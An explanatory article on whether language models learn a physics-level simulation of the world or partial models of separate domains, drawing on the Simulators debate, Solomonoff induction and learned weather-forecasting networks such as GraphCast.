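# Do language models simulate the world at the level of physics, or hold partial models of separate domains?

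## What the question asks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained to predict how passages continue in an enormous body of writing. Much of that writing describes the world, so a network that predicts it well has presumably learned something about the world. Researchers disagree about what it has learned. Some expect good enough prediction to lead to a model of the world built up from physical law, while others expect many partial models, each fitted to one kind of problem and not necessarily consistent with the rest. The answer affects how far people can rely on a model's predictions about situations that nobody has written about.

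### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These guesses add up to a probability for the whole text, because the chain rule of probability breaks the one into the other, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out:

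$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_N)=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2)\times\cdots\times P(w_N\mid w_1 \cdots w_{N-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and so on up to the last, $w_N$, and the bar means "given". A network that computed every factor on the right-hand side exactly would have a complete statistical description of the text.

During training, a network might be given the text "She knocked the mug of hot coffee off the table, and it", where the author's next word was "shattered". Its prediction is scored by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If it gave "shattered" a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 5% the loss is 3.0, and at 100% it is zero. The training program then calculates how each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) contributed to the loss,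 and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The loss depends only on the probability a network gives to the actual next token. If one network represents the fall of the mug and another has only learned common phrases, but both give "shattered" the same probability, they get the same score. The question is therefore hard to settle from performance alone, because good prediction is evidence that a network is doing something useful internally but only weak evidence of what it is doing.

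The loss also can't reach zero, because the words so far leave a lot open. The mug might land on tile or carpet. The author might be a novelist or someone filling in an insurance claim, and in a cartoon script the mug may well bounce. Greenblatt (2023) argues in *Two problems with simulators as a frame* that a prediction therefore corresponds to a spread over all the hidden circumstances that could have produced the text, never to one simulated reality. Greenblatt's example is a news item, datelined New York, in which the politician John McCain turns up bartending at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model assigned about 90% probability to the item coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but it could hardly have identified which of the paper's writers was responsible. In the coffee example, too, the network has to predict the writing of an unknown author, and the mug matters only so far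 as it changes what that author would write.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to a prediction of the next token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. At the end, the network converts the list at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Parameters are fixed after training, while activations change with every input, so anything the network represents about this particular mug must be in the activations. To generate text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the passage and does another forward pass.

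### One mug at four levels of detail

A world model is a network's internal representation of some part of the world and how it changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs. If a researcher could read the hardness of a floor off the activations, but the network's predictions did not depend on it, the hardness would not be part of the network's world model. Stricter, formal definitions also exist, and they differ on what counts as proof.

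The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out actions there first. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts this history and notes that researchers still disagree about what such a model contains and how faithful it is. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. This definition allows different models to cover different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction. Under a definition this broad, both sides of the dispute can agree that language models have world models, but they disagree about whether those models simulate the world at the level of physics or are partial models of separate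 domains.

The most detailed level of description is atoms. A mug holding a quarter of a litre of coffee contains roughly 8 × 10²⁴ water molecules, not counting the ceramic, the table, the air and the woman's elbow. The complete physical description of every particle is called the microstate. (Quantum mechanics complicates the description, but the idea is the same.) At this level, one set of laws determines how the mug cracks as bonds between atoms give way, and how the coffee spreads and cools, so there is no need for a separate fact that mugs are fragile. A physics-level model is appealing because nobody has to add a rule for each new kind of event.

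Almost none of this detail affects what a person would notice. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with fewer variables, as temperature replaces the motions of the molecules. A coarse-grained mug is a Newtonian body with a mass, a position, a velocity and a spin. If it falls from a table 75 centimetres high, it takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$, about 0.39 seconds, to land, and hits the floor at 3.8 metres per second. But the laws of motion for a solid body no longer determine whether it breaks. A person or a training process has to supply a breaking strength for the ceramic, and a separate account of how liquids flow.

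A model at the level of everyday objects is coarser still. It contains a mug, some coffee, a table and a floor, with relations like "on" and "in" and properties like "hot" and "fragile". Its rules have no numbers: unsupported things fall, fragile things break on hard floors, and broken containers lose their liquid. From these rules it predicts that the mug will fall, break and spill the coffee. The model still tracks state, so three sentences later in the text it represents the mug as being in pieces on the floor and should give a low probability to anyone taking a sip from it.

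At the lowest level, a language model uses only word patterns. "Knocked", "mug" and "off the table" tend to come before "shattered" and "spilled", and a network can use this pattern to predict words without representing a mug. Such a network relies on a heuristic, a rule that gives the right output on a limited set of inputs without tracking the state of what is described. Heuristics can score very well. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell (2025) describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It had partly learned to detect rulers, because lesions photographed beside a ruler were more often malignant in its training data.

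The differences between the levels are clearer if the table is on the Moon. The Newtonian model needs only a lower value for gravity. It then predicts that the mug will fall for almost a second and land at 1.6 metres per second, which a sturdy mug might survive. The everyday model needs an extra rule that things fall gently on the Moon. The word patterns still favour "shattered", unless the training text included a lot about dishes falling in low gravity.

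### Knowing physics, representing it and running it

The claim that a language model "understands physics" can mean any of three things, and people who argue about it often shift from one meaning to another.

The weakest version of the claim is that the model knows physics as a subject. It can state Newton's laws, solve the problem of the falling mug when it appears as homework, and explain why the coffee would behave differently in orbit. *Quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the internet contains plenty of text about people letting go of things, as well as text about things dropped on the Moon, Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. A model can learn the basics of gravity from the everyday descriptions and a deeper account from the rest. There is no serious dispute that current models know physics in this sense.

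A stronger claim is that the model represents a situation in physical variables, so that its activations encode a height, a speed or a mass as it processes the text about the mug. Being able to solve physics problems does not guarantee this. A physics teacher reading a novel does not work out the impact speed of every dropped cup, though she could if someone asked. Likewise, a language model might give the fall time as 0.39 seconds when asked, but represent only "mug, fragile, falling" when processing a story.

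The strongest claim is that the model predicts by stepping those variables forward. Starting from the mug at the edge of the table, it would compute where the mug is a hundredth of a second later, use that result to compute the next position, and carry on until the mug meets the floor. A prediction made this way, by advancing a state step by step through time, is a rollout. Representing the variables does not guarantee a rollout either. A network could encode the height of the table and go straight to the landing speed with the formula $v=\sqrt{2gh}$, with no moments in between. It could also have learned, with no formula at all, that mugs falling from above knee height usually break. In both cases the activations would contain a genuine physical quantity, and nothing would be running. (The formula would still be physics. For a simple fall, someone can apply the law without stepping. For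 colliding shards and splashing coffee no such formula exists, and physicists have to step.)

A system can also simulate objects without being able to answer questions about physics. A video game's physics engine represents a mug as a body and updates its state sixty times a second, but it cannot answer questions about Newton. Simulation does not require physical variables either, since a model of everyday objects can take the mug from "on the table" to "in the air" to "in pieces on the floor".

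Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, has proposed a series of increasingly capable kinds of model, which Mitchell describes using the solar system. A look-up table stores fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can give their relative positions at different times, but it contains no forces. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell compared the way language models keep track of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and in early 2025 knew of little evidence that they perform detailed causal simulation.

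Text generation can also confuse the question, because a model writing a story does advance the text step by step, one token at a time. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested treating the text as the state and the model as the rule that updates it. That is a fair description of generation, but it leaves open whether anything inside a forward pass resembles a falling mug.

### The two views and the ground between them

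The dispute took shape on alignment forums, websites where people discuss how to make advanced AI safe, after a September 2022 essay described GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, as a "simulator". Many readers found the word clarifying, but others objected. A commenter replying to a later forum post, *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, whose author had yet to see anyone disagree with the essay, named Habryka, Turner, Barnes and Greenblatt as critics. Part of the trouble was that the essay relied heavily on a physics metaphor, which some readers took literally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) used the term "predictive models" instead.

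On the physics-level view, processes in the world produce text, and a model can keep improving its predictions of the text only by learning those processes. They all run on physics, so with enough training the model should eventually learn physics. *The Limit of Language Models* briefly makes this argument. It points to the log files, measurements and experiment records in the training data, and concludes that in the limit a model must learn "the conditional structure of the universe", meaning what happens under which conditions. At its extreme, this implies a model that works from something like the microstate of the mug. But a footnote in the post explains that learning the universe means learning "an efficient map" of it, and the caveats allow that human writing may be compatible with more than one possible universe.

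On the partial-models view, the network learns whatever lowers the loss in each kind of text, and what it learns for one kind need not fit with what it learns for another. It may have separate models of falling objects, hot drinks, how embarrassed people behave and how thrillers are paced, each with its own variables. Such a network could apply the law of cooling correctly in an exercise and then write a story in which coffee steams for three hours. In the most extreme version of this view, networks learn what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another. A partial model is more than a bag of heuristics because it tracks the state of its own small part of the world.

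Many positions lie between the extremes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so a model will probably represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant things. The two views also combine the level of detail with whether there is a single model or many, though these could vary independently. A network might have one consistent model of the world made entirely of everyday objects, with no physics. It might equally have several precise physical models, of orbits, circuits and falling bodies, that share nothing. The same network may also work at different levels for different texts, using Newtonian variables for a homework problem, everyday objects for a novel, and word patterns for a cliché about spilled milk.

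## The case that prediction leads to a physics-level model

Most text has causes outside the text. Suppose a student pours coffee at 90°C into a mug, leaves it in a room at 20°C and records its temperature every five minutes as 90.0, 83.0, 76.7, 71.0 and 65.9. One network has learned only that the next reading should be up to six degrees lower than the last, so it spreads its probability evenly over the sixty values from 59.9 to 65.8, and its loss on the next reading is about 4.1. Another network has learned that the gap between the coffee and the room shrinks by a tenth each time. It predicts 61.3, and if it splits its probability evenly among three values to allow for an imprecise thermometer, its loss is about 1.1. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the network that has learned the law of cooling.

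The case for a physics-level model extends this reasoning to everything people write. A ship's log depends on the weather, a lab report on an experiment, and a novel on what went on in the novelist's brain. A better model of any of these causes gives better predictions of the text, and all the causes obey the same physical laws, so a predictor that keeps improving should eventually learn those laws. The forum essay on the limit of language models supports this by treating modelling as transitive. Text models the world, so "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A language model models text, so it models the world too. The essay treats humanity's recorded knowledge as the least such a model could learn in the limit, because a good enough predictor could also draw conclusions implicit in the records that nobody has drawn yet.

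The reasoning works for any physical regularity that leaves a trace in text, but information can be lost at each stage. A photograph of a map can't show a ditch that the mapmaker left out. The student's notebook gives the temperature of the coffee to a tenth of a degree but not the position of any molecule.

### What a perfect predictor has to match

The best-known version of the argument is "Simulators", the September 2022 essay that set off the dispute. Its author, who writes as janus, was then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. The argument rests on a property of the loss. Let $p(w)$ be the true probability that token $w$ comes next, and $q(w)$ the probability the network gives it. The network's average loss is then

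$$-\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no network's loss can be lower than this. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. A network with the lowest possible loss must therefore give the true probabilities for every passage that can occur.

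Janus argued that the true probabilities come from whatever process produced the data. For data about the world, that process follows the laws of physics, which specify what happens under which conditions. Given unlimited examples from every possible starting condition, a learner could find these probabilities by counting what followed what, but the result would be an endless table. The laws of physics contain the same information in a far more compact form, so janus equated finding the right theory of physics with minimising predictive loss.

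The mathematics is sound, but it only concerns outputs. An infinite lookup table, a physics engine and a mixture of special rules all have the same loss if they give the same probabilities. Janus also noted that a passage of text usually leaves out most of the conditions that led to the next word, and that if the training data cover only some conditions, many different "laws" may fit them equally well and disagree everywhere else. Perfect prediction therefore leads to physics only if the learner has some reason to prefer the compact description.

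### Why the shortest program might run physics

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a method of prediction with exactly this preference. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, write the total weight of a string of bits $x$ as

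$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x^*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The sum covers each program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits longer than its rival counts for about a million times less. To find the probability that the next bit is $b$, the method takes the weight of $xb$, the data with that bit added, and divides it by the weight of the data alone:

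$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose the data are everything people have ever written. One program contains separate rules for falling mugs, cooling coffee, tides, and so on. Another contains the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe, and an address that picks out the right planet and archive within the universe it computes. It needs the address because it has to output only that text, not the whole universe.

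The physics program is long but its length is fixed, while the collection of rules gets longer with each new kind of event. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the physics program takes a million bits and each everyday rule takes a thousand. At 1,100 kinds of event, the collection is longer by 100,000 bits, and Solomonoff's formula gives the physics program $2^{100{,}000}$ times as much weight. Nobody knows the real numbers. The laws are short, but the address might be very long, since it also has to specify how marks on paper or a disk become the bits in the data. Both programs also need extra bits for events that their rules leave to chance.

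A program's running time does not affect its weight in the formula. A program could simulate every particle since the Big Bang to predict one notebook without losing any weight. This is the main reason Solomonoff induction can favour prediction from atoms upward, and it is also the biggest difference between the method and anything people can build.

If such a predictor existed, it would be very accurate. *The New AI* cites a result by Marcus Hutter that, in essence, bounds its number of errors by the number any other predictor makes, even one that already has the true probabilities. Wan and Mei use a related theorem of Hutter's. If a computable process generates the data, the expected squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities $\mu$. So the simpler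 the process behind the data, the less error the predictor can accumulate while learning it.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but some researchers have asked whether language models approximate it. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do. Wan and Mei try to prove a similar claim about training. They treat a trained network as part of a program that reproduces a given text. The program also contains a compressed code for the text, a count of decoding steps and a random seed for generating what comes after. Better prediction allows a shorter code, which raises the text's weight in a restricted version of Solomonoff's sum. Wan and Mei show that this restricted sum never exceeds the full one, and conclude that training approximates the full sum from below.

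This does not come close to showing that a network runs anything like the shortest program. The bound goes in one direction only, and any good compressor would satisfy it, including one made of a million unrelated rules. Wan and Mei also move the network's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters add nothing to the program's length. But the penalty on length was the only reason to expect a physics-level model. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down, and all of those bits would add to the program's length under the original formula.

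*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds two difficulties. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, so the weight each program gets depends on the choice of machine. Computable approximations to the method also don't always converge. So even if a language model approximates the method in some way, the guarantees for the ideal method don't automatically apply to it. The theory explains why a predictor with unlimited computing power might discover physics, but it gives little reason to think that training a network would have the same result.

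### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, used Solomonoff induction to argue that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from very little data. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second to a civilisation with an average IQ of 140. The first four million or so bits form an image, and another image follows every ten years. After two images, physicists have equations for how the objects in them move. They have to make a major revision after the third, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky considers this far below the theoretical limit. He illustrates the limit with an infinitely powerful computer that simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for the ones that contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order.

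The story's most disputed claim concerns a superintelligence that watches an apple fall through a webcam. By the third frame, Yudkowsky wrote, it would have general relativity under consideration as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the leading one. (Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration.)

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a reply in 2023. Titotal accepts that a superintelligence could work out from a few frames that objects exist in three dimensions, and soon afterwards that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, but argues that getting from there to Newton's law of gravity is much harder. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them with about 0.02 newtons. On video, the apples fall side by side and show no attraction. The same video could come from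 an accelerating spaceship, or from a world where the ground pulls on things. To prefer Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

General relativity is even harder to infer, because the evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory came from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun. Titotal also revealed that the post's two pictures, of an apple and of grass, were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity.

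The two sides partly disagree about what the claim means. If "hypothesis" means an equation on a long list, a mind that had explored enough mathematics could have listed general relativity before it saw an apple. Titotal acknowledges a similar reading but takes the passage to mean that the frames themselves would make the theory reasonably probable. On that reading, titotal has the better argument, because more intelligence doesn't help a mind choose between theories that predict the same data.

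Unlike the webcam's footage, a language model's training text includes the observations of Mercury, accounts of the experiments and the finished equations, so titotal's objection doesn't rule out the model learning general relativity. The objection does count against the step from "physics caused this text" to "predicting this text requires physics". For a falling apple, assuming constant acceleration gives the same prediction as Einstein's theory to any accuracy a webcam or a novel could record, so a predictor that has learned both gains nothing by using the harder one.

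### What the holders actually claim

Arun Jose describes the limit most directly in terms of physics. Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes a language model as a prior over possible worlds, which the prompt narrows to the worlds that fit it. If a prompt states that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and then introduces the last public broadcast, a powerful model would take into account how society might have changed by then and how long before the impact the broadcast would go out. At the limit, the model would have what Jose calls the "physics prior". Jose adds that no model could actually reach this limit, because it would take too much computation. The useful question is what level of abstraction a given model works at, and more powerful models have better abstractions.

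An abstraction can be better without being more detailed. The law of cooling is a better abstraction of the coffee than "readings go down". It is also more useful for predicting the notebook than a list of molecules, because nobody could fill in the list. Models could therefore keep improving in Jose's sense without getting closer to modeling atoms.

In the comments on "Simulators", a reader with a doctorate in molecular dynamics objected that simulating physics is very hard and that training would probably produce shortcuts and heuristics instead. Another reader thought janus had only meant a "textphysics engine", or learned rules for how text unfolds. Janus confirmed that reading and added that even a model that had learned microscopic physics could not use it for most text, because the input does not specify the microscopic state. Such a model has to work at a higher level of abstraction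 and treat the words as evidence about things it cannot observe.

The misunderstanding persisted. When Habryka later argued that the essay's core thesis was wrong, Charlie Steiner, another forum member, replied with two readings of "GPT is a simulator". On the reading he considered correct, generating text is the simulation. The text so far is the state, and GPT contains learned rules for how one state of the text leads to the next. On the reading he considered mistaken, GPT internally represents the physical state of the Earth, steps it forward and predicts the next token from the result. The first reading does not specify what happens inside a forward pass. It is also close to true by definition, as Greenblatt had pointed out in reply to a similar suggestion under *Two problems with simulators as a frame*. A state is informative when it summarises the past, but here it is the entire past,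 so any process would fit the description.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simulator Theory* comes closest to stating the literal view plainly. A December 2024 version described models trained on a large body of text as simulating "the mechanics underlying our world". Editors later changed this to the mechanics of the process that generated the text, whether the writers or the things they wrote about. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes reports hearing people reason as if current models simulated physics and derived the next token from the result. But Barnes was not confident that anyone really believed this, and a commenter on the post said they would be surprised if anyone meant it literally about low-level features of reality.

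None of the people usually associated with the view that language models simulate the world from atoms up clearly advocates it. Yudkowsky describes an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power, Jose describes a limit that no model reaches, and janus draws an analogy. Critics who refute the literal view are mostly refuting a misreading. The weaker claim that does have supporters is that better prediction makes models learn more of the processes behind the text, at whatever level of detail helps them predict it.

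### One prediction, many possible worlds

Greenblatt's objections bear on this weaker claim too. The main one, that a prediction is a spread over possible sources, has a simple formula. If $z$ stands for everything the text leaves unsaid (in the McCain news item, the newspaper, the author and the date), the correct probability of the next token is

$$P(w\mid \text{text})=\sum_z P(z\mid \text{text})\,P(w\mid z,\text{text})$$

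Greenblatt argues that this sum still includes many possibilities no matter how capable the model becomes. Running one detailed simulation and reporting its outcome would be a mistake, because it would put nearly all the probability on one continuation when several are likely.

One commenter replied that they had always taken "simulator" to imply a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the right interpretation of janus's essay, and objected only that people don't normally use the word that way. Averaging over possible worlds can still involve physics. Weather forecasters, for example, run a physical model dozens of times from slightly different starting points and count how often it rains. But a network that worked this way would need many simulations for each token, rather than the single simulation assumed in the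 literal view.

Barnes raises a related problem that is harder to answer. Suppose someone prompts a model for the results of a very expensive experiment that nobody has run. The right prediction is whatever would have followed the prompt if it had appeared in the training data, and it would most likely have appeared there because somebody made the results up. A perfect predictor might therefore invent plausible results even if it could compute the real ones. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives a smaller example, with reviews of non-existent films in the voices of characters known for telling the truth. A faithful simulation of such a character might say it had never heard of the film, but a text that starts as a film review usually continues as one.

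A defender could point out that the inventive writer is also part of the physical world. But the relevant physics is then in the writer's brain, and the text contains almost no physical data about that brain.

Greenblatt also disputes janus's suggestion that a low loss guarantees realistic long texts. In Greenblatt's example, a good language model is given an extra token that never occurs in real writing. The altered model assigns this token a probability of 1% at every step and, once it has appeared, repeats it forever. The average loss rises by only about 0.01, because $-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01$. But in 1,000 generated tokens, the extra token has a 99.996% chance of appearing, and everything after it will be garbage. Greenblatt notes that a model with a perfect loss could not behave like this, since its output would follow the same distribution as the data. The example is artificial, but it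 shows that a model with a nearly perfect loss can lack a property that a perfect predictor must have.

### How far the argument goes for a finite model

Greenblatt sees little point in studying the limit, because a system extremely close to the best possible loss would be so capable that the world would have changed radically before anyone built it. Barnes likewise expects AI to transform the world before anyone has a system they understand to be simulating physics. The limit essay still expects text prediction to scale to superintelligence, but concedes that the training data and the network's design may keep real models from reaching the theoretical bound. To apply to models that people can train, the argument has to hold short of the limit, for networks with finite parameters and finite computation per token.

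A language model tends to learn first whatever lowers its average loss most, which may not be a physical law. Suppose temperature readings make up one token in a million. Learning the law of cooling might lower the loss on each reading by 3.0, which lowers the average loss by three millionths. A slightly better rule for commas that lowers the loss by 0.001 on one token in twenty lowers the average by fifty millionths, so the model would learn the comma rule first. But once it has learned the common patterns, it can only improve by learning rarer ones, and a larger model with more data should eventually learn the law of cooling. That part of the physics-level view seems right, and it is most plausible for text such as instrument logs, where the numbers closely follow a law and earlier numbers give the starting conditions.

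The case for going from many physical regularities to one underlying physics is much weaker. Solomonoff induction favors a single physics because every extra rule makes the program longer, and longer programs get less weight. A network has a fixed number of parameters whether it learns one general law or a thousand special ones, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts the text, not on whether it uses the same law in a notebook and in a novel. Sharing a law would free some parameters for other purposes, which helps when they are scarce, but separate rules may be easier for training to find.

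## The case that models hold partial models of separate domains

People who doubt that prediction leads to a single underlying physics disagree about what it leads to instead. Some expect one connected model of the world, with most of its detail near the writer. Others expect models of how things behave, without the underlying laws. A third group thinks language models mostly solve problems and simulate very little, and a fourth expects little more than a huge collection of heuristics.

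### More detail near the writer

Suppose a language model is predicting a letter being written in a kitchen in Leeds. The next line may well mention rain on the window, but it almost certainly won't mention rain in Peru. Say that representing whether it is raining in Leeds lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in 500, an average reduction of 0.001 per token. Representing the rainfall to the nearest millimetre might add a hundredth of that, because few letters give a figure, and representing the positions of the raindrops would add nothing measurable. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to represent more detail near the writer because of diminishing returns like these.

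Hubinger and colleagues reached this view while arguing against the narrower view that a language model simulates only the author. Authors respond to the people and things around them, so a model that predicts authors well must also cover those surroundings. But it can't cover everything, so a system that predicts tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum has to pick out the few aspects of the world that bear on those posts. Hubinger and colleagues also expect networks to use capacity on "fiddly details" such as synonyms and formatting, but these are fairly easy to predict. As the gains from predicting them shrink, relatively more capacity should go to larger events.

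On this view, the parts of the model stay connected. Hubinger and colleagues picture a web of hidden facts about the world, in which evidence about one fact changes the others. Suppose a text states that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he returned home to family, while a model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead. Two models with no shared state could not combine biography and geology in this way. The web is only a conceptual picture, and Hubinger and colleagues think that only research on the insides of networks can show how they turn an understanding of the world into predictions.

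A network learns a rule only from text where the rule lowers its loss. It should therefore have fine-grained rules for subjects that people write about in fine detail, such as transistors, and none for the path of a crack through a particular mug. This counts against one argument for the physics-level view, which holds that if a model can add detail wherever the text calls for it, it must already have the rules for the finer levels, the finest of which are the laws of physics.

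### Forecasting the weather without its equations

A model can also be partial because it covers how something behaves but not why. Roger Dearnaley, a software engineer and former physicist, argued this in the discussion of the "Simulators" essay. Dearnaley compared language models with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting network, and suggested that both learn patterns in behaviour without working through the underlying physical processes.

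Conventional weather forecasts use the equations of physics, but at a much coarser scale than atoms. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into cells, which in its main high-resolution forecast are about 11 kilometres across at the equator and stacked in 137 layers. Each cell has a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture give the rate at which each value is changing. A supercomputer uses these rates to move all the values forward by a short time step, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Clouds and gusts smaller than a cell don't appear on the grid, so forecasters add approximate formulas for their average effect.

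GraphCast contains none of these equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) describes a network that takes in the world's current weather and the weather six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Each of these snapshots has 227 values at each of about a million points. The network condenses them onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points, passes information around the mesh through 16 layers, and converts the result back to the full grid. For a ten-day forecast, it repeats this forty times, using its own previous output as input. The developers trained its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast beat ECMWF's forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It took less than a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's forecast took about an hour on a supercomputer.

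A network can predict a physical system very well without being given its equations. However, GraphCast still predicts physical variables step by step, using a learned rule in place of the laws. Its designers chose those variables, whereas a language model has to find its own in text. GraphCast's training data also relies on physics, because ECMWF uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between past observations. GraphCast therefore supports the idea that a network can predict without the laws, but not that it can predict without tracking a state.

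Leaving out detail can even improve a forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small disturbances. Networks trained on the complete data made errors on the slow variables about seven times as large as those of networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wider intervals. Pangu-Weather, a forecasting network with versions that use different time steps, showed the same pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Errors in small, fast disturbances grow quickly and spread to the large systems. A network that doesn't represent the disturbances avoids these errors and can still learn the disturbances' average effect.

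These coarse networks also lack the real atmosphere's butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance grows until it changes the weather on a large scale. Researchers can also train them to run backwards, and one network reconstructed the weather up to 6.5 days into the past. The physical equations can't do this, because running friction and the mixing of heat in reverse makes small errors grow out of control. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues gave the toy networks complete data, errors in the networks' backward runs grew out of control too. This is some evidence for the physics-level view, since the same kind of network behaved more like the physics once its data captured more of the physics. But written text contains far less fine physical detail than any weather archive.

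### When the learned forecast should fail

Dearnaley expects a learned model to fail when something its training data could not have taught it becomes important, and mentions global warming as a possible cause of such a failure in GraphCast. Record-breaking weather is a natural test of this prediction. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that learned models were competitive on the kinds of extremes found in their training data, but physics-based models still did better on records. The largest comparison covered more than 160,000 local heat records on land in 2020 alone, and ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat GraphCast and two other networks at nearly all lead times. The networks predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which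 the weather broke the old record.

Other results from 2026 favor the AI models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts by the information they contain rather than their raw values. By that measure, GraphCast beat ECMWF's forecast for every variable, type of record and lead time. A forecast that was always three degrees too cool on the hottest days could still score well if it identified the right days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that networks that give a range of possible outcomes missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. *Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar advantage across most of the variables and lead times it examined.

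Some of the original failure probably came from the training objective. If 38°C and 44°C are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 41°C. A network trained on squared error will therefore tend to underpredict records even when it has learned the correct probabilities.

Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in a network's training data. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest fall in the region's training data, and GraphCast forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. By contrast, when researchers removed all strong tropical cyclones from another network's training data, it did poorly at forecasting the most violent ones. Similarly, a mug falling on the Moon is not really new to a language model if people have written about other things falling there.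 The model should fail when the outcome depends on a cause that no text on any subject has described.

### A hash and the text behind it

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that language models predict text by taking a state and developing it forward in time, as both kinds of weather forecast do. Habryka regards this as the key feature of a simulator. The clearest example comes from Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Hash functions are easy to run forwards but designed to be as hard as possible to run backwards.

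Suppose someone picks a password at random from a list of a million common ones, computes its SHA-256 hash, and posts the hash followed by the password on one line. The hash has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. Simulating the writer helps a network little in predicting the password, because the simulated writer has one chance in a million of picking the right one. The network could simulate the writer repeatedly, hash each choice and keep the one that matches, but that might take a million runs of the hash function, far more than fit in a forward pass. Without those runs, the best it can do is spread its probability over the list, for a loss of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.8$ on the password. It will also lose about 177 on the hash, whose characters look random.

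If the password comes first, the loss on it is still 13.8, but a network that can run the hash function once can then predict the hash perfectly. For a predictor with unlimited computation, the total loss is 13.8 in either order, because the chain rule gives both lines the same probability. For a network with limited computation, the two lines are very different problems, even though the same person produced both in the same way.

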